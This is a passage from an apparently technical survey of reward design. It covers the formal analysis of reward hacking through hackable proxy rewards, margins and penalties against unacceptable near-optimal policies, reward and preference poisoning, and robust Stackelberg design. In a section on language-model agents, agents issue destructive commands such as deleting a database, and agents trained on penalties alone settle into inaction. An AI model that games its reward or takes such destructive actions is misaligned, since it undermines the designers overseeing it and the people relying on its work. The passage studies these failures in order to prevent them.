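To prove this in one direction, suppose we have the lists. A reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others then makes exactly the policies that follow the lists optimal. Conversely, given a reward, the permitted actions in each state are those with the highest Q\*. Here "optimal" has to mean optimal from every state, because a policy judged only from the starting state could prescribe forbidden actions in states it never reaches and still be optimal.

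Forbidding actions state by state always produces a set of this shape, so a reward can express it exactly. The XOR task does not have this shape, because the actions it permits in one ward depend on the choice in the other. Tasks that require randomness do not have it either. Skalse and Abate's example is playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, which can never be the only optimal policy.

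Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, shows that a designer can separate more sets of acceptable policies by using several reward functions, each with a minimum return. A policy counts as acceptable if it reaches every minimum. Each reward function cuts the space of occupancy measures with a plane. A single plane can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones only if no mixture of acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of unacceptable ones. With enough planes, it suffices that no single unacceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as a mixture of acceptable ones. Deterministic policies sit at corners of the polytope of occupancy measures, so they meet this condition as long as no acceptable policy shares an occupancy measure with an unacceptable one.

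Two reward functions, each with a minimum return, are enough for XOR. In Miura's example, adapted to the wards, the first gives 1 for each charge and has a minimum return of 2, while the second gives −1 for each charge and has a minimum return of −8. The discounted number of charges must therefore lie between 2 and 8. At γ = 0.9, this number is 0 for "neither", about 4.7 or 5.3 for one ward, and 10 for "both".

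Randomization undermines this too. A coin toss between "both" and "neither" gives an expected count of 5 and passes, although the robot does the wrong thing every night. More reward functions would not help because, by the same calculation as before, this coin toss has the same occupancy measure as one between "A only" and "B only", which is right every night. The designer has to change the state instead, for example by recording whether the robot charged in the last ward. A reward of −1 for repeating the last action and 0 otherwise then expresses the task. Bowling and colleagues note that follow-up work by Abel and others resolves such examples by constructing extra state.

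One reward function and one minimum return are enough to limit the probability of a bad event, but a single reward generally can't express that limit combined with a goal. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside degenerate cases, no Markov reward ranks all policies the way "maximize speed, subject to a limit" does. Bowling and colleagues say the difficulty arises because such objectives violate the classical axioms. Suppose the hospital allows the shortcut on at most 1% of trips. It prefers always taking the back corridor (return 9.0) to taking the shortcut on 2% of trips and the main corridor otherwise, because the second option breaks the limit. If each option is mixed half and half with the main corridor, the first has a return of 9.5, while the second uses the shortcut on exactly 1% of trips and has a return of 9.999, so the hospital now prefers the second. Ranking policies by expected return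 can't produce this reversal.

### Containment is much easier

All of these results concern exact expression, where the reward has to separate every acceptable policy from every unacceptable one, or even rank all policies correctly. The inclusion requires only that no unacceptable policy scores well, so acceptable policies may score badly.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) shows how to make any chosen deterministic policy optimal. A designer can choose an acceptable policy and set the reward to 0 for its actions and −1 for all others. A policy's return is then minus its expected discounted number of deviations from the chosen policy, so the policies within ε of optimal are exactly those for which this number is at most ε.

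| Acceptable behaviour in the two wards | Equal version | Range version | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge in ward A only | yes | yes | yes |
| Charge in at least one ward | no | yes | yes |
| Charge in exactly one ward | no | no | yes |

The table covers deterministic policies. If randomized policies are also allowed, containment is possible at a positive tolerance exactly when some deterministic policy and every policy that deviates from it rarely enough are acceptable. This condition is sufficient because scaling up the penalty in the construction reduces the number of deviations the tolerance allows. It is necessary because every reward has a deterministic optimal policy and each deviation from it lowers the return by a bounded amount, so policies with few enough deviations are always near-optimal.

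The designer can therefore run a quick test by checking whether any deterministic policy is acceptable. If the hospital wants the robot to carry controlled drugs by an unpredictable route, none is, so no Markov reward can ensure that every near-optimal policy is acceptable.

The construction penalizes every other good policy, and the designer must already know one good policy in full, which may take many bits to specify. At that point it might be simpler to program the robot to follow that policy. The reward also works poorly if something blocks the chosen route. If the shortcut through the operating area takes 5 steps outside the main corridor and the back corridor takes 20, the robot loses less reward by taking the shortcut.

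Permitting several actions per state, as in Skalse and Abate's condition, keeps more good policies. But if all permitted actions earn 0, staying put scores as well as delivering the medicines. A useful reward has to keep the original incentive to deliver, which makes it hard to compute. Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard even to approximate the smallest change to the original reward that makes every near-optimal policy acceptable, so they solve an easier surrogate problem.

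### When a proxy must disagree with the true reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* on a set of policies if the proxy ranks some policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. If no two policies in the set are ranked in opposite orders, the rewards are unhackable.

In the paper's example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room adds 1 to the true reward. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choices are deterministic. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which has a higher true reward. If the robot can randomize, the attic-and-bedroom proxy is hackable too. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both rewards, while cleaning the kitchen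 every day and the attic on nine days out of ten scores lower on the proxy (0.9) but higher on the true reward (1.9).

Each reward has a direction in the space of occupancy measures along which return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small step raises one return and lowers the other. Any set of policies that allows small steps in every direction therefore contains a pair that the two rewards rank differently. The only exceptions are when the two rewards rank all the policies identically or when at least one of them gives every policy the same return.

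For any positive tolerance ε, the near-optimal set leaves room to vary the policy. One can add a little randomness to an optimal policy in every state, then vary each action probability slightly, without losing more than ε in total. So restricting attention to policies that score well on the proxy does not remove the disagreement.

A proxy reward can rank two policies differently from the true reward and still have only acceptable near-optimal policies. Suppose the hospital robot can drive on the left or right of the main corridor. The proxy return is 10.00 on the left and 10.02 on the right, while the true return is 10.00 on the left and 9.98 on the right. The only other plan is a shortcut with a proxy return of 5.0. At a tolerance of 0.05, all near-optimal policies under the proxy use the shortcut on less than 1% of trips. If the hospital accepts that, they are all acceptable.

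Unhackability does not guarantee the inclusion either. A constant reward is unhackable with respect to every other reward, but it makes every policy optimal, including the unacceptable ones.

The results are more hopeful for finite sets of policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that every reward then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant on the set nor equivalent to the original. To find one, they gradually turn the reward into its opposite and stop as soon as some strict ranking becomes a tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem, which fails if all the policies' occupancy measures lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a second reward can only rank them the same way, reverse their order or make them tie. The theorem applies to deterministic policies in a finite process, but not to a near-optimal set that includes randomized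 ones. It also guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so the designer's proxy may still be hackable.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, because it counts disagreements of any size and disagreements about policies that training is unlikely to find. They suggest ignoring pairs of policies whose true returns differ by less than some threshold. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares the optimized policy with a base policy, such as typical human driving, and counts it as reward hacking only if the optimized policy has a lower true return than the base.

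That is closer to an acceptable set, although a proxy counts as hackable only when an *optimal* policy for it falls below the base. The inclusion requires every near-optimal policy to stay above the base. If the hospital takes the back corridor as its base, with a return of 9.0 against a best of 10.0, the earlier tolerance rule gives a sufficient condition: κ + 2η/(1−γ) must be at most 1.0. At γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.5, the proxy may be wrong by up to 0.0025 per step. However, the comparison depends on the reward used to measure returns. If that reward counts only delivery speed, the shortcut through the operating area has a return of 9.9 and passes.

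## Designing a reward with a margin against unacceptable policies

The hospital robot's reward counts only delivery speed, so taking the shortcut through the operating area gives a return only 0.1 below the best plan's. An obvious fix is to deduct a penalty each time the robot enters that area. The penalty must be large enough that no policy can use the shortcut often and still come within ε of the best return.

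### The ε/Δ bound

Let the margin Δ be the least return that the robot loses by choosing an unacceptable plan instead of the best one. Suppose it chooses an unacceptable plan with probability q. Acceptable plans return at most J\*, and unacceptable plans return at most J\* − Δ. The return of the whole policy is therefore at most

$$(1-q)\,J^* + q\,(J^*-\Delta) = J^* - q\Delta.$$

An ε-optimal policy returns at least J\* − ε, so qΔ ≤ ε, and

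$$q \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta}.$$

The bound q ≤ ε/Δ is the tightest that follows from ε and Δ alone. If an unacceptable plan loses exactly Δ, a policy can choose it with probability ε/Δ, choose the best plan otherwise, and still be within ε of optimal. If Δ is no larger than ε, the bound excludes nothing.

Most tasks involve many decisions in a row. For these, define the gap of an action as the return the agent loses by taking it once and acting optimally afterwards:

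$$g(s,a) = \max_b Q^*(s,b) - Q^*(s,a).$$

The gap is zero for the best action in a state and positive for any worse one. The performance-difference identity gives the shortfall of any policy as frequency times gap, added up:

$$J^* - J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, g(s,a).$$

At any point in a trip, the forecast return is the reward collected so far plus the best return still available. This forecast starts at J\* on average and ends at the return the robot collects. Each action lowers it, on average, by that action's discounted gap, so the gaps add up to the shortfall.

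None of the terms is negative, so if every forbidden action has a gap of at least Δ, the expected discounted number of forbidden actions under an ε-optimal policy is at most ε/Δ. The bound holds for randomized policies and policies that depend on the past, but discounting makes it weaker for late violations. As calculated earlier, keeping the chance of a violation in the first 100 steps below 1% at γ = 0.99 requires capping the discounted number at about 0.0036. At ε = 0.5, the cap requires a Δ of about 139.

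### Why rare states escape

The identity multiplies each gap by how often the policy takes the action, so a terrible action in a rare state may barely lower the average return. Suppose that on one trip in 1,000 the robot finds a patient collapsed in the corridor. It should stop and call for help, and driving on lowers its return by 100. A policy that always drives on loses an average of only 0.1 per trip, well within a tolerance of 0.5. The gap would have to exceed 500 to exclude that policy, and 50,000 to keep the chance of driving on below 1% when the robot finds a patient.

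*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) uses the same identity to find rewards that enforce a target policy. If a policy departs from the target with probability above δ in some state, its return is lower than the target's by at least δ times the margin times a lower limit on how often each state is visited. The designer can compensate for a small limit by scaling up the rewards, but if the limit is zero, the guaranteed loss is zero at any scale.

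Including the rare state in training more often is usually a better remedy than a gap of 50,000. If 10% of training trips started with a collapsed patient, always driving on would reduce the average reward by 10 per trip, so a gap of 100 would be enough to exclude that policy. Alternatively, the designer can use the stricter definition of near-optimality, which limits the shortfall from every starting state. Driving on with probability q then loses 100q when a trip starts with a collapsed patient, so at ε = 0.5 the probability can't exceed 0.5%. However, the training method then has to produce near-optimal behaviour in a situation that the robot rarely meets.

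### How large a penalty the robot needs

Without a penalty, the robot's margin is 0.1, so a policy that always takes the shortcut is near-optimal at ε = 0.5. A penalty of 0.9 per entry lowers the shortcut's return to 9.0 and raises the margin to 1.

| Penalty per entry | Margin Δ | Largest near-optimal share of trips by the shortcut (ε = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 50% |
| 4.9 | 5 | 10% |
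| 49.9 | 50 | 1% |

The penalty of 0.9 excludes the policy that always takes the shortcut, which is the policy a designer would probably check. But a robot that takes the shortcut on half of its trips loses 0.5 and is still near-optimal. Limiting the shortcut to 1% of trips requires a margin of 50, five times the return of a perfect delivery.

These figures assume that the agent's shortfall stays at 0.5 as the penalty grows. Suppose the shortfall is instead always 5% of the range of returns. A penalty of 49.9 then widens the range to between −40 and 10 and raises the shortfall to 2.5, which allows the agent to take the shortcut on 5% of trips. Raising the penalty further doesn't help, because the range and the margin grow together. Before relying on a large penalty, a designer should check whether the shortfall grows with it.

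### What a large penalty costs

So far, the robot has entered the operating area only on purpose. Suppose a door in the main corridor sometimes misdirects it, so that it enters the operating area by accident on 0.5% of trips. With a penalty of P per entry, the main corridor returns 10 − 0.005P on average. The back corridor never leads into the operating area and still returns 9.0, so it becomes the best plan once P exceeds 200. At P = 500, for example, the main corridor returns only 7.5.

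The hospital may not want this, since it has given up a full unit of return on every trip to prevent one accidental entry per 200 trips. But if it counts accidents towards its 1% limit, a penalty of 49.9 is too small. Deliberate entries can then use only about half of that limit, so the penalty has to be about 100. As long as the main corridor remains the best plan, no penalty can guarantee a limit much below 0.75%.

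A cruder calculation works without knowing the accident rate. Let B be the best return for speed alone, and b the speed return of some policy that never enters the operating area. A near-optimal policy must score at least b − ε after penalties, and it can't earn more than B before them. Its expected number of entries per trip is therefore at most

$$\frac{B-b+\varepsilon}{P}.$$

For the robot this is (10 − 9 + 0.5)/P, so P = 150 guarantees a 1% limit. At that penalty the main corridor still scores 0.25 higher than the back corridor.

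Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, look for a penalty large enough for any task. They study undiscounted tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and prove that the optimal policy minimizes the chance of ending unsafely if the reward for doing so is below

$$\min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min}-R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards, and D is the longest expected time to finish among policies that eventually finish. C is the smallest difference between two policies' chances of ending safely. The robot's chance of ending safely differs by 0.005 between the two corridors, so C is at most 0.005, and dividing by it multiplies the required penalty by at least 200. With a penalty that large, the robot takes the back corridor however urgent the delivery is.

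The theorem covers only optimal policies and applies even to penalties barely past the threshold, so it doesn't provide a margin for near-optimal ones. In a small grid with a lava square, where a quarter of the agent's moves went astray, Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that larger penalties slowed learning. With a fixed training budget, slower learning could leave the agent with a larger shortfall, which would use up some of the margin the penalty was meant to create.

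Sometimes no fixed penalty produces the behaviour the designer wants. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, gives an example in which every penalty leads to a solution that either breaks the limit or satisfies it by more than necessary and does worse on the objective as a result. The robot has the same problem if the hospital allows entries on at most 0.25% of trips. The fastest policy within that limit uses each corridor half the time and has a speed return of 9.5. For any P below 200, the best policy always uses the main corridor and breaks the limit. For any P above 200, it always uses the back corridor and is slower than necessary. At exactly 200 the two corridors tie, so even a tiny error can change which one the robot uses.

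Agents that earn a bonus for randomness give every action some probability, so no finite penalty reduces their discounted risk of a violation to zero. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) proves that a large enough penalty brings this risk below any chosen positive level.

### Penalties in language-model agents

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) tested penalties on language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer. The model earned a reward for completing the task, and a rule-based program checked each command and deducted reward for destructive ones, such as deleting a database. On the TerminalBench benchmark, Li and Shi trained a 4-billion-parameter model five times with the penalty and five times without.

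The penalty reduced violations from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode. Success rates were 12.2% without it and 9.7% with it, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The penalized model also issued more productive commands, about 13 per episode compared with 4. But both versions rarely completed a task, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much the penalty would reduce a capable agent's performance. On simpler simulated tasks, where success rates were high, the penalty raised the share of episodes without violations from near zero to almost 100%.

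When Li and Shi removed the reward for success and kept the penalty, every run ended with a success rate of zero. They call this the inaction trap. The robot would fall into it too, because staying put earns the highest possible return when the reward consists only of penalties. Adding a penalty to the success reward was not always enough. To get reliable results, Li and Shi also needed a small credit for following each rule and a few demonstrations of how to comply.

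The experiment measures how particular trained models behave and does not bound the worst near-optimal policy. An average of 0.66 violations per episode would also be far too many for the hospital. The bound also assumes the penalty applies to every violation. If the hospital's sensors miss half of all entries at random, doubling the penalty restores the average deduction. But if one door has no sensor, no penalty will deter a robot from using it.

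### Keeping the design away from ties

A designer who has to pay for changes to the reward has a reason to make the margin as small as possible. The smallest payment that can change an agent's choice leaves the agent indifferent between its original choice and the one the designer wants, so the design works only if the agent breaks the tie in the designer's favor.

Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, show how this can lower a defender's score in computer security. A defender places decoys in a network, and an attacker who knows the placement probabilities chooses a target. Standard methods compute the best placement by assuming that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. On a network of 16 machines, the resulting placement left five targets exactly tied for the attacker. The defender's predicted score was −76.92, but the actual score was about −77.4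 against attackers who choose by quantal response. With an older system for scoring vulnerabilities, the predicted score was −63.1 and the actual score was about −80.

Against a noisy attacker, the defender cannot reliably break the tie by changing the placement very slightly, because the noise outweighs a tiny advantage. The usual defence of the standard method, which relies on such a change, therefore fails. For the quantal robot with τ = 0.1, the main corridor becomes 100 times as likely as the shortcut only when the margin reaches 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. The worst-case bound requires a far larger margin, 50, for a 1% limit. Which figure to use depends on how far the designer trusts the model of the robot's mistakes. In game theory, the robust Stackelberg equilibrium requires no such model and is chosen to guard against the most harmful near-best response.

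Wu and colleagues build the margin into the design. Their designer can distribute a limited amount of extra reward over states and actions, and each way of distributing it is an allocation. Every deterministic policy is best for some region of reward functions, and policies tie where regions meet. An *interior-point allocation* puts the agent's reward function strictly inside a region, so any small enough change to the reward leaves the agent's best policy the same.

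Such an allocation protects against three errors in the designer's model of the agent. The designer can be wrong about how the agent breaks ties, because there are no harmful ties inside a region. The agent can misperceive the extra reward, as long as the error is too small to take it across the border. The agent can also sometimes choose a worse option. Every policy with a different occupancy measure has a strictly lower return, so the ε/Δ argument applies, and a slight departure from optimal behaviour can make the outcome only slightly worse for the designer.

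Wu and colleagues prove that a robust solution exists under mild conditions. Some condition is necessary, because in their grid example a designer limited to 1 unit can at best make the two routes tie. With a limit of 1.1, the designer could add 1.05 to the less rewarding route and put it ahead by 0.05.

A mixed-integer linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers, computes the robust solution. Variables restricted to 0 and 1 can record which action the agent takes in each state, while the others hold rewards and returns. Requiring a margin tightens inequalities that the program already needs. This probably helps explain why, in experiments, the robust design did not take much longer to compute than the standard one, while resisting modelling errors better.

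Later work has not always taken this precaution. Wei (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, studies a leader who pays several independent agents to change their behaviour at the least cost. The algorithm provably converges to a stationary point, where no small change in the payments improves the leader's result to first order. But the leader's calculation assumes that every agent responds optimally, so it does not cover an agent whose return is 0.1 below its best.

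### A margin in reward and a margin in return

Wu and colleagues' allocations have a reward margin c, which differs from the Δ in the bound. If every entry of the reward function changes at once, each by up to c in either direction, the best policy will still be the best. The return margin Δ is how much return the agent loses by choosing an unacceptable policy.

The two are related through occupancy. As noted earlier, reward errors of up to c can narrow the gap in return between the best policy π\* and another policy π by c times the total absolute difference between their occupancy measures. If π\* stays best under every such error, then

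$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) \ \ge\ c \sum_{s,a} \left|\mu^{\pi^*}(s,a)-\mu^{\pi}(s,a)\right|.$$

In the other direction, the total difference can't exceed 2/(1−γ). If the return of π\* exceeds that of every other deterministic policy by at least Δ, the reward margin is therefore at least Δ(1−γ)/2. At γ = 0.99, a return margin of 1 guarantees a reward margin of only 0.005.

The collapsed patient shows why a designer needs to know both the reward margin and the return margin. The reward margin measures protection against wrong rewards. Stopping is worth 100 more than driving on, so an agent that optimizes perfectly would still stop if each of the two rewards were wrong by just under 50. However, an agent with a shortfall of 0.5 may drive on every time, because doing so loses only 0.1 per trip. The return margin measures protection against this kind of incomplete optimization. The tolerance rule given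 earlier combines both kinds of error into one ε, which is convenient but sometimes far too cautious about rewards in rare states.

### The smallest change that makes behaviour admissible

Banihashem and colleagues look for the smallest change to an existing reward, measured by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes to individual rewards. They also favor good performance under the original reward. In their surrogate problem, they choose one admissible policy and require every near-optimal deterministic policy to take the same actions as that policy in all the states the chosen policy visits.

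For processes in which actions do not affect later states, they give an exact solution. In each state s, the designer finds a threshold x, lowers any competing reward above x to x, and sets the reward of the best admissible action to x + ε/μ(s), where μ(s) is the share of discounted time spent in that state. Dividing by μ(s) makes the gap larger in rarer states, as in the case of the collapsed patient. A state that takes up a thousandth of the discounted time needs a gap of 1,000ε.

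If we treat the robot's four plans as actions in a single state, x = 9.7 when ε = 0.5. The main corridor's reward rises from 10.0 to 10.2, and the shortcut's falls from 9.9 to 9.7. This change has length 0.28, while penalizing only the shortcut would require a change of length 0.4.

The smallest change to the reward leaves a gap of exactly ε between the two plans. This is enough for Banihashem and colleagues because they consider only deterministic policies and count a policy as near-optimal only if it loses less than ε. If randomized policies are allowed, a robot that takes the shortcut on 99% of its trips loses 0.495 and still counts as near-optimal. Computing the change with 100ε instead of ε would mean a near-optimal robot could take the shortcut on less than 1% of its trips, but the change to the reward would have to be much larger.

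When actions do affect later states, Banihashem and colleagues use a local search. It starts from the admissible policy with the best original return, then forbids one of that policy's actions and finds the best policy that remains. If the new policy gives a better balance between performance and the size of the reward change, the search continues from there. They compared the result with two simpler targets in three small grids at ε = 0.1, using a score where lower is better.

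| Grid | Best admissible policy | Policy chosen to limit the loss per action | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding a cliff edge | 1.59 | 3.93 | 1.59 |
| Avoiding an action that an attacker could hijack | 14.96 | 5.00 | 3.82 |
| Keeping off the grass | 9.46 | 17.26 | 7.92 |

In the grid with the hijackable action, the goals have rewards of 50, 10 and 5, and the designer must keep the agent from going to the goal worth 50. The local search steers the agent to the goal worth 5, because steering it to the goal worth 10 would take larger changes to the reward. A designer who cares more about performance can give it more weight in the score. The method needs a full table of states and actions, so it doesn't apply directly to agents built on large neural networks.

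It also assumes that the designer can set each reward separately. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) drops this assumption for linear decision processes, in which rewards and transition probabilities depend linearly on a set of features. The paper considers an attacker who wants to impose a target policy, and calculates the largest advantage that a permitted change can give that policy. A low-cost attack is possible only if this advantage is positive. The calculation also extends to a set of target policies, so a designer could use it to check whether any margin is available. For example, if the hospital's reward could depend only on the distance driven, it could not penalize the shortcut without penalizing every other route of the same length.

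## Designing against the worst near-optimal response

Banihashem and colleagues assume that the agent picks the worst of its near-optimal policies. Other fields have studied this assumption in a more general setting, where one party commits to a decision and another responds. Game theorists call this setting a Stackelberg game between a leader and a follower, and operations researchers call it a bilevel optimization problem. In reward design, the designer is the leader and the agent is the follower.

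### Three versions of one game

Suppose a contractor runs the hospital robot and earns 10 per trip, whether the robot takes the main corridor or the shortcut through the operating area. The hospital values a trip by the main corridor at 5 and a trip by the shortcut at 0. If it pays the contractor a bonus b for each trip by the main corridor, the hospital's payoff is 5 − b for those trips and 0 for trips by the shortcut.

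In the optimistic version of this problem, the contractor breaks ties in the hospital's favour, so the hospital pays nothing. In the pessimistic version, the contractor breaks ties against the hospital, so the hospital has to pay, but any positive amount is enough. In the near-optimal-robust version, the contractor may choose any route that costs it less than δ, and the hospital prepares for the worst of these. The table uses δ = 0.5.

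| Version | Bonus | Payoff the hospital expects | Payoff if the contractor picks the worst route costing it less than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Pessimistic | just above 0, say 0.01 | 4.99 | 0 |
| Near-optimal-robust | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The pessimistic version has no best bonus, because half of any positive bonus would also work. *Stackelberg Games with Convex Risk Measures* (2026) gives an example where no best choice exists even though each side has only two actions. The pessimistic version is also harder to compute. According to *A Review of Bilevel Optimization* (2025), the optimistic version reduces to an ordinary optimization problem under suitable convexity assumptions, while the pessimistic version effectively has three levels.

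The hospital can break a tie with a bonus of 0.01, which costs almost nothing, so it might think ties are a minor problem. More generally, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that, in almost all finite games where the leader can randomize, the leader can get as close as it likes to the optimistic payoff even if the follower breaks ties against it.

However, *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that in almost all such games, the best optimistic strategy is either a single action with no harmful tie or a randomized strategy with a harmful tie. For any given response by the follower, the leader's payoff is linear in the probabilities the leader assigns to its actions, so the best strategy that produces this response lies at a corner of the set of strategies that produce it. Unless that corner is a single action, the follower is indifferent there between the response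 the leader wants and another one. As with the network decoys described earlier, moving slightly away from the tie doesn't protect the leader from a follower who may accept a slightly lower payoff.

### Constraints that hold for every near-optimal response

Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2019), in *Near-optimal robust bilevel optimization*, build the tolerance into the designer's constraints. The designer chooses x to minimize a cost F, and the agent responds by minimizing its own cost f. If φ(x) is the lowest cost the agent can reach, its near-optimal set is

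$$\mathcal{Z}(x;\delta) = \{z \text{ feasible} : f(x,z) \le \phi(x) + \delta\}.$$

The designer then solves

$$\min_{x,v} F(x,v) \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \in \mathcal{Z}(x;0), \quad G_k(x,z) \le 0 \ \text{ for all } z \in \mathcal{Z}(x;\delta) \text{ and all } k.$$

If x is a reward function and the constraints G_k describe the acceptable policies, the last condition requires every near-optimal policy to be acceptable. The formula evaluates the designer's own objective F only at the optimal response v that suits the designer best, so F may be worse under other near-optimal policies. In a stricter version, the designer minimizes the highest value of F over the near-optimal set. The first version suits a hospital that requires sterility (a constraint G_k) but can tolerate an occasional slow delivery (a higher F).

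In the paper's first example, the designer wants x to be as small as possible but needs the agent's response to be at least 1 − x/10. The agent makes its response as large as possible, up to 1 + x/10. At x = 0, the agent's best response is 1, which just meets the requirement. With a tolerance of 0.1, the agent may stop at 0.9, so the designer has to raise x to 0.5. The agent's best response is then 1.05, and its worst near-optimal response is 0.95, which is exactly the requirement.

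The near-optimal set usually contains infinitely many responses, so a computer can't check them one at a time. If the agent's problem and the constraints are linear, duality can replace these checks with a short proof. For example, multiplying qΔ ≤ ε by 1/Δ proves the ε/Δ bound on q for every near-optimal policy at once. The multiplier 1/Δ is called a certificate.

Besançon and colleagues treat the multipliers as extra unknowns, so the solver searches for a design and its certificates together. This gives a single problem with finitely many constraints, but it is hard to solve because some constraints multiply two unknowns. The permitted multipliers for each constraint form a polyhedron, and if any certificate works, then one at a corner works. The researchers therefore list the corners in advance and require at least one corner per constraint to be a working certificate, which turns the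 problem into a mixed-integer linear program.

The corners stay fixed in this linear version only because the designer changes the limits on the agent and not its objective. Reward design changes the objective, so the corners can move. For example, the multiplier 1/Δ shrinks as the penalty on the shortcut grows. Certificates still work, but the designer can't list the corners beforehand.

### What the robust version costs

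To find out how often optimistic designs fail, Besançon and colleagues solved 100 test problems optimistically and then let the agent deviate. The smallest tolerance was 1% of the agent's objective value, or 0.05 if that was larger. At that tolerance, some near-optimal response broke a constraint in 57 problems, and in 40 of those only one constraint failed. Another 12 designs met every constraint at the smallest tolerance but failed when it rose to three times the objective value. These were not reward-design problems, so the rates may not carry over, but the experiment shows that optimistic designs can fail even when no one built them to.

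Sometimes no robust design exists. Of 1,000 small random problems, 366 had no solution at δ = 0.01 and 676 had none at δ = 12. Some of the 366 may have had no solution even with a perfectly optimal agent, so the increase is more informative than the starting figure. Where a robust design did exist, it was usually almost as good for the designer as the optimistic one. But this comparison leaves out the problems that had become infeasible, where requiring robustness hurt the designer most.

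The radius of near-optimal feasibility is the largest tolerance at which a robust design exists. In the paper's second example, the stated constraints give a radius of 4, although the printed value is 5. If an agent's shortfall exceeds the radius, the designer has to improve the agent, relax the constraints or change the environment, for instance by locking a door.

Computing time also grows quickly with problem size. On a laptop, the main optimization step took 0.2 seconds on average for problems with five variables and five constraints at each level, and 207 seconds with ten of each. The version that multiplies unknowns ran out of time or memory on all but the smallest problems.

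Besançon, Anjos and Brotcorne (2020), in *Complexity of near-optimal robust versions of multilevel optimization problems*, explain why the robust version is nevertheless not a harder kind of problem in theory. They treat the worst near-optimal response as chosen by a third player, an adversary. Adding a player usually moves a problem up the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes that starts with P and NP. But the adversary's problem is the agent's problem with a different objective and one extra constraint, that the response be within δ of the agent's optimum. If those changes don't make the agent's type of problem harder, the robust version stays at the same level of the hierarchy as the original.

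The condition can fail when a constraint is convex but not linear in the agent's response, because finding the worst response is then NP-hard in general. A limit on the discounted number of forbidden actions avoids this problem because it is linear in the occupancy measure. The condition can also fail when the extra constraint destroys the structure that makes some combinatorial problems easy, so finding the worst deterministic route within a tolerance can be harder than finding the worst randomized one.

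### Robust Stackelberg equilibria

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, study finite games with payoffs between 0 and 1. The leader commits to a probability distribution x over its actions, and the follower picks a response j from the set

$$BR_\delta(x) = \{\, j : u_f(x,j) > \max_{j'} u_f(x,j') - \delta \,\},$$

where u_f is the follower's payoff. In a δ-robust Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader's strategy has the highest payoff against the worst response in this set.

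The strict inequality guarantees that a solution exists for every positive δ. If the set also included responses exactly δ worse for the follower than its best response, some games would have no solution. In the contractor game, a bonus of exactly 0.5 would no longer rule out the shortcut, but any larger bonus would, and there is no smallest bonus above 0.5.

How much the leader gives up depends on how easily it can steer the follower. Let Γ be the largest number such that, for every response, some strategy of the leader makes that response better for the follower than all others by at least Γ. Gan and colleagues call this the inducibility gap and prove that for δ < Γ,

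$$\text{robust payoff} \ \ge\ \text{optimistic payoff} - \frac{\delta}{\Gamma}.$$

The proof mixes two strategies. The leader plays its optimistic strategy with probability 1 − δ/Γ. With probability δ/Γ, it plays the strategy that makes its desired response better than any other by a margin of Γ. The first strategy makes that response at least as good as any other, and the second adds an advantage of (δ/Γ) × Γ = δ, so no other response is in the set. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, mixing lowers the leader's payoff by at most δ/Γ. With Γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, for example, the loss is at most 0.1.

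The robust payoff never rises as δ grows. While δ is below Γ, the payoff changes continuously, and it approaches the optimistic payoff as δ approaches zero. Once δ reaches Γ, the payoff can drop suddenly. A designer who is unsure of δ should therefore check that Γ is comfortably larger than any plausible value of δ. Neither the optimistic strategy nor the strategy that guards against every possible response is a safe substitute for the robust strategy, because in one game both do worse than it by at least a quarter of the payoff scale.

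The set BR_δ contains only single actions. It covers a follower that randomizes among near-best actions, but not one that occasionally takes a much worse action and is near-optimal only on average. If δ limits the average loss in the contractor game, the best bonus is √(5δ), or about 1.58, and the hospital can guarantee itself only about 2.34 instead of 4.5. Besançon and colleagues' linear version covers policies that are near-optimal only on average if the agent's decision is an occupancy measure.

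Finding a robust strategy is hard when the follower has many responses. Gan and colleagues prove that with n responses, getting within 1/(2n) of the best robust payoff is NP-hard. Their exact method solves a linear program for each set of responses that could be near-optimal, and for each choice of the follower's best response and the leader's worst response within that set. With 10 responses, this takes 28,160 linear programs, which is manageable. But even a small decision process can have tens of thousands of deterministic policies, which gives far too many sets to check. Gan and colleagues also give an approximation method whose running time grows more slowly with n, but with 10 actions on each side and an error of 0.1, it would have to search around more than 10¹⁴ strategies. If Γ is larger than δ, the mixture used in the proof is a much faster alternative.

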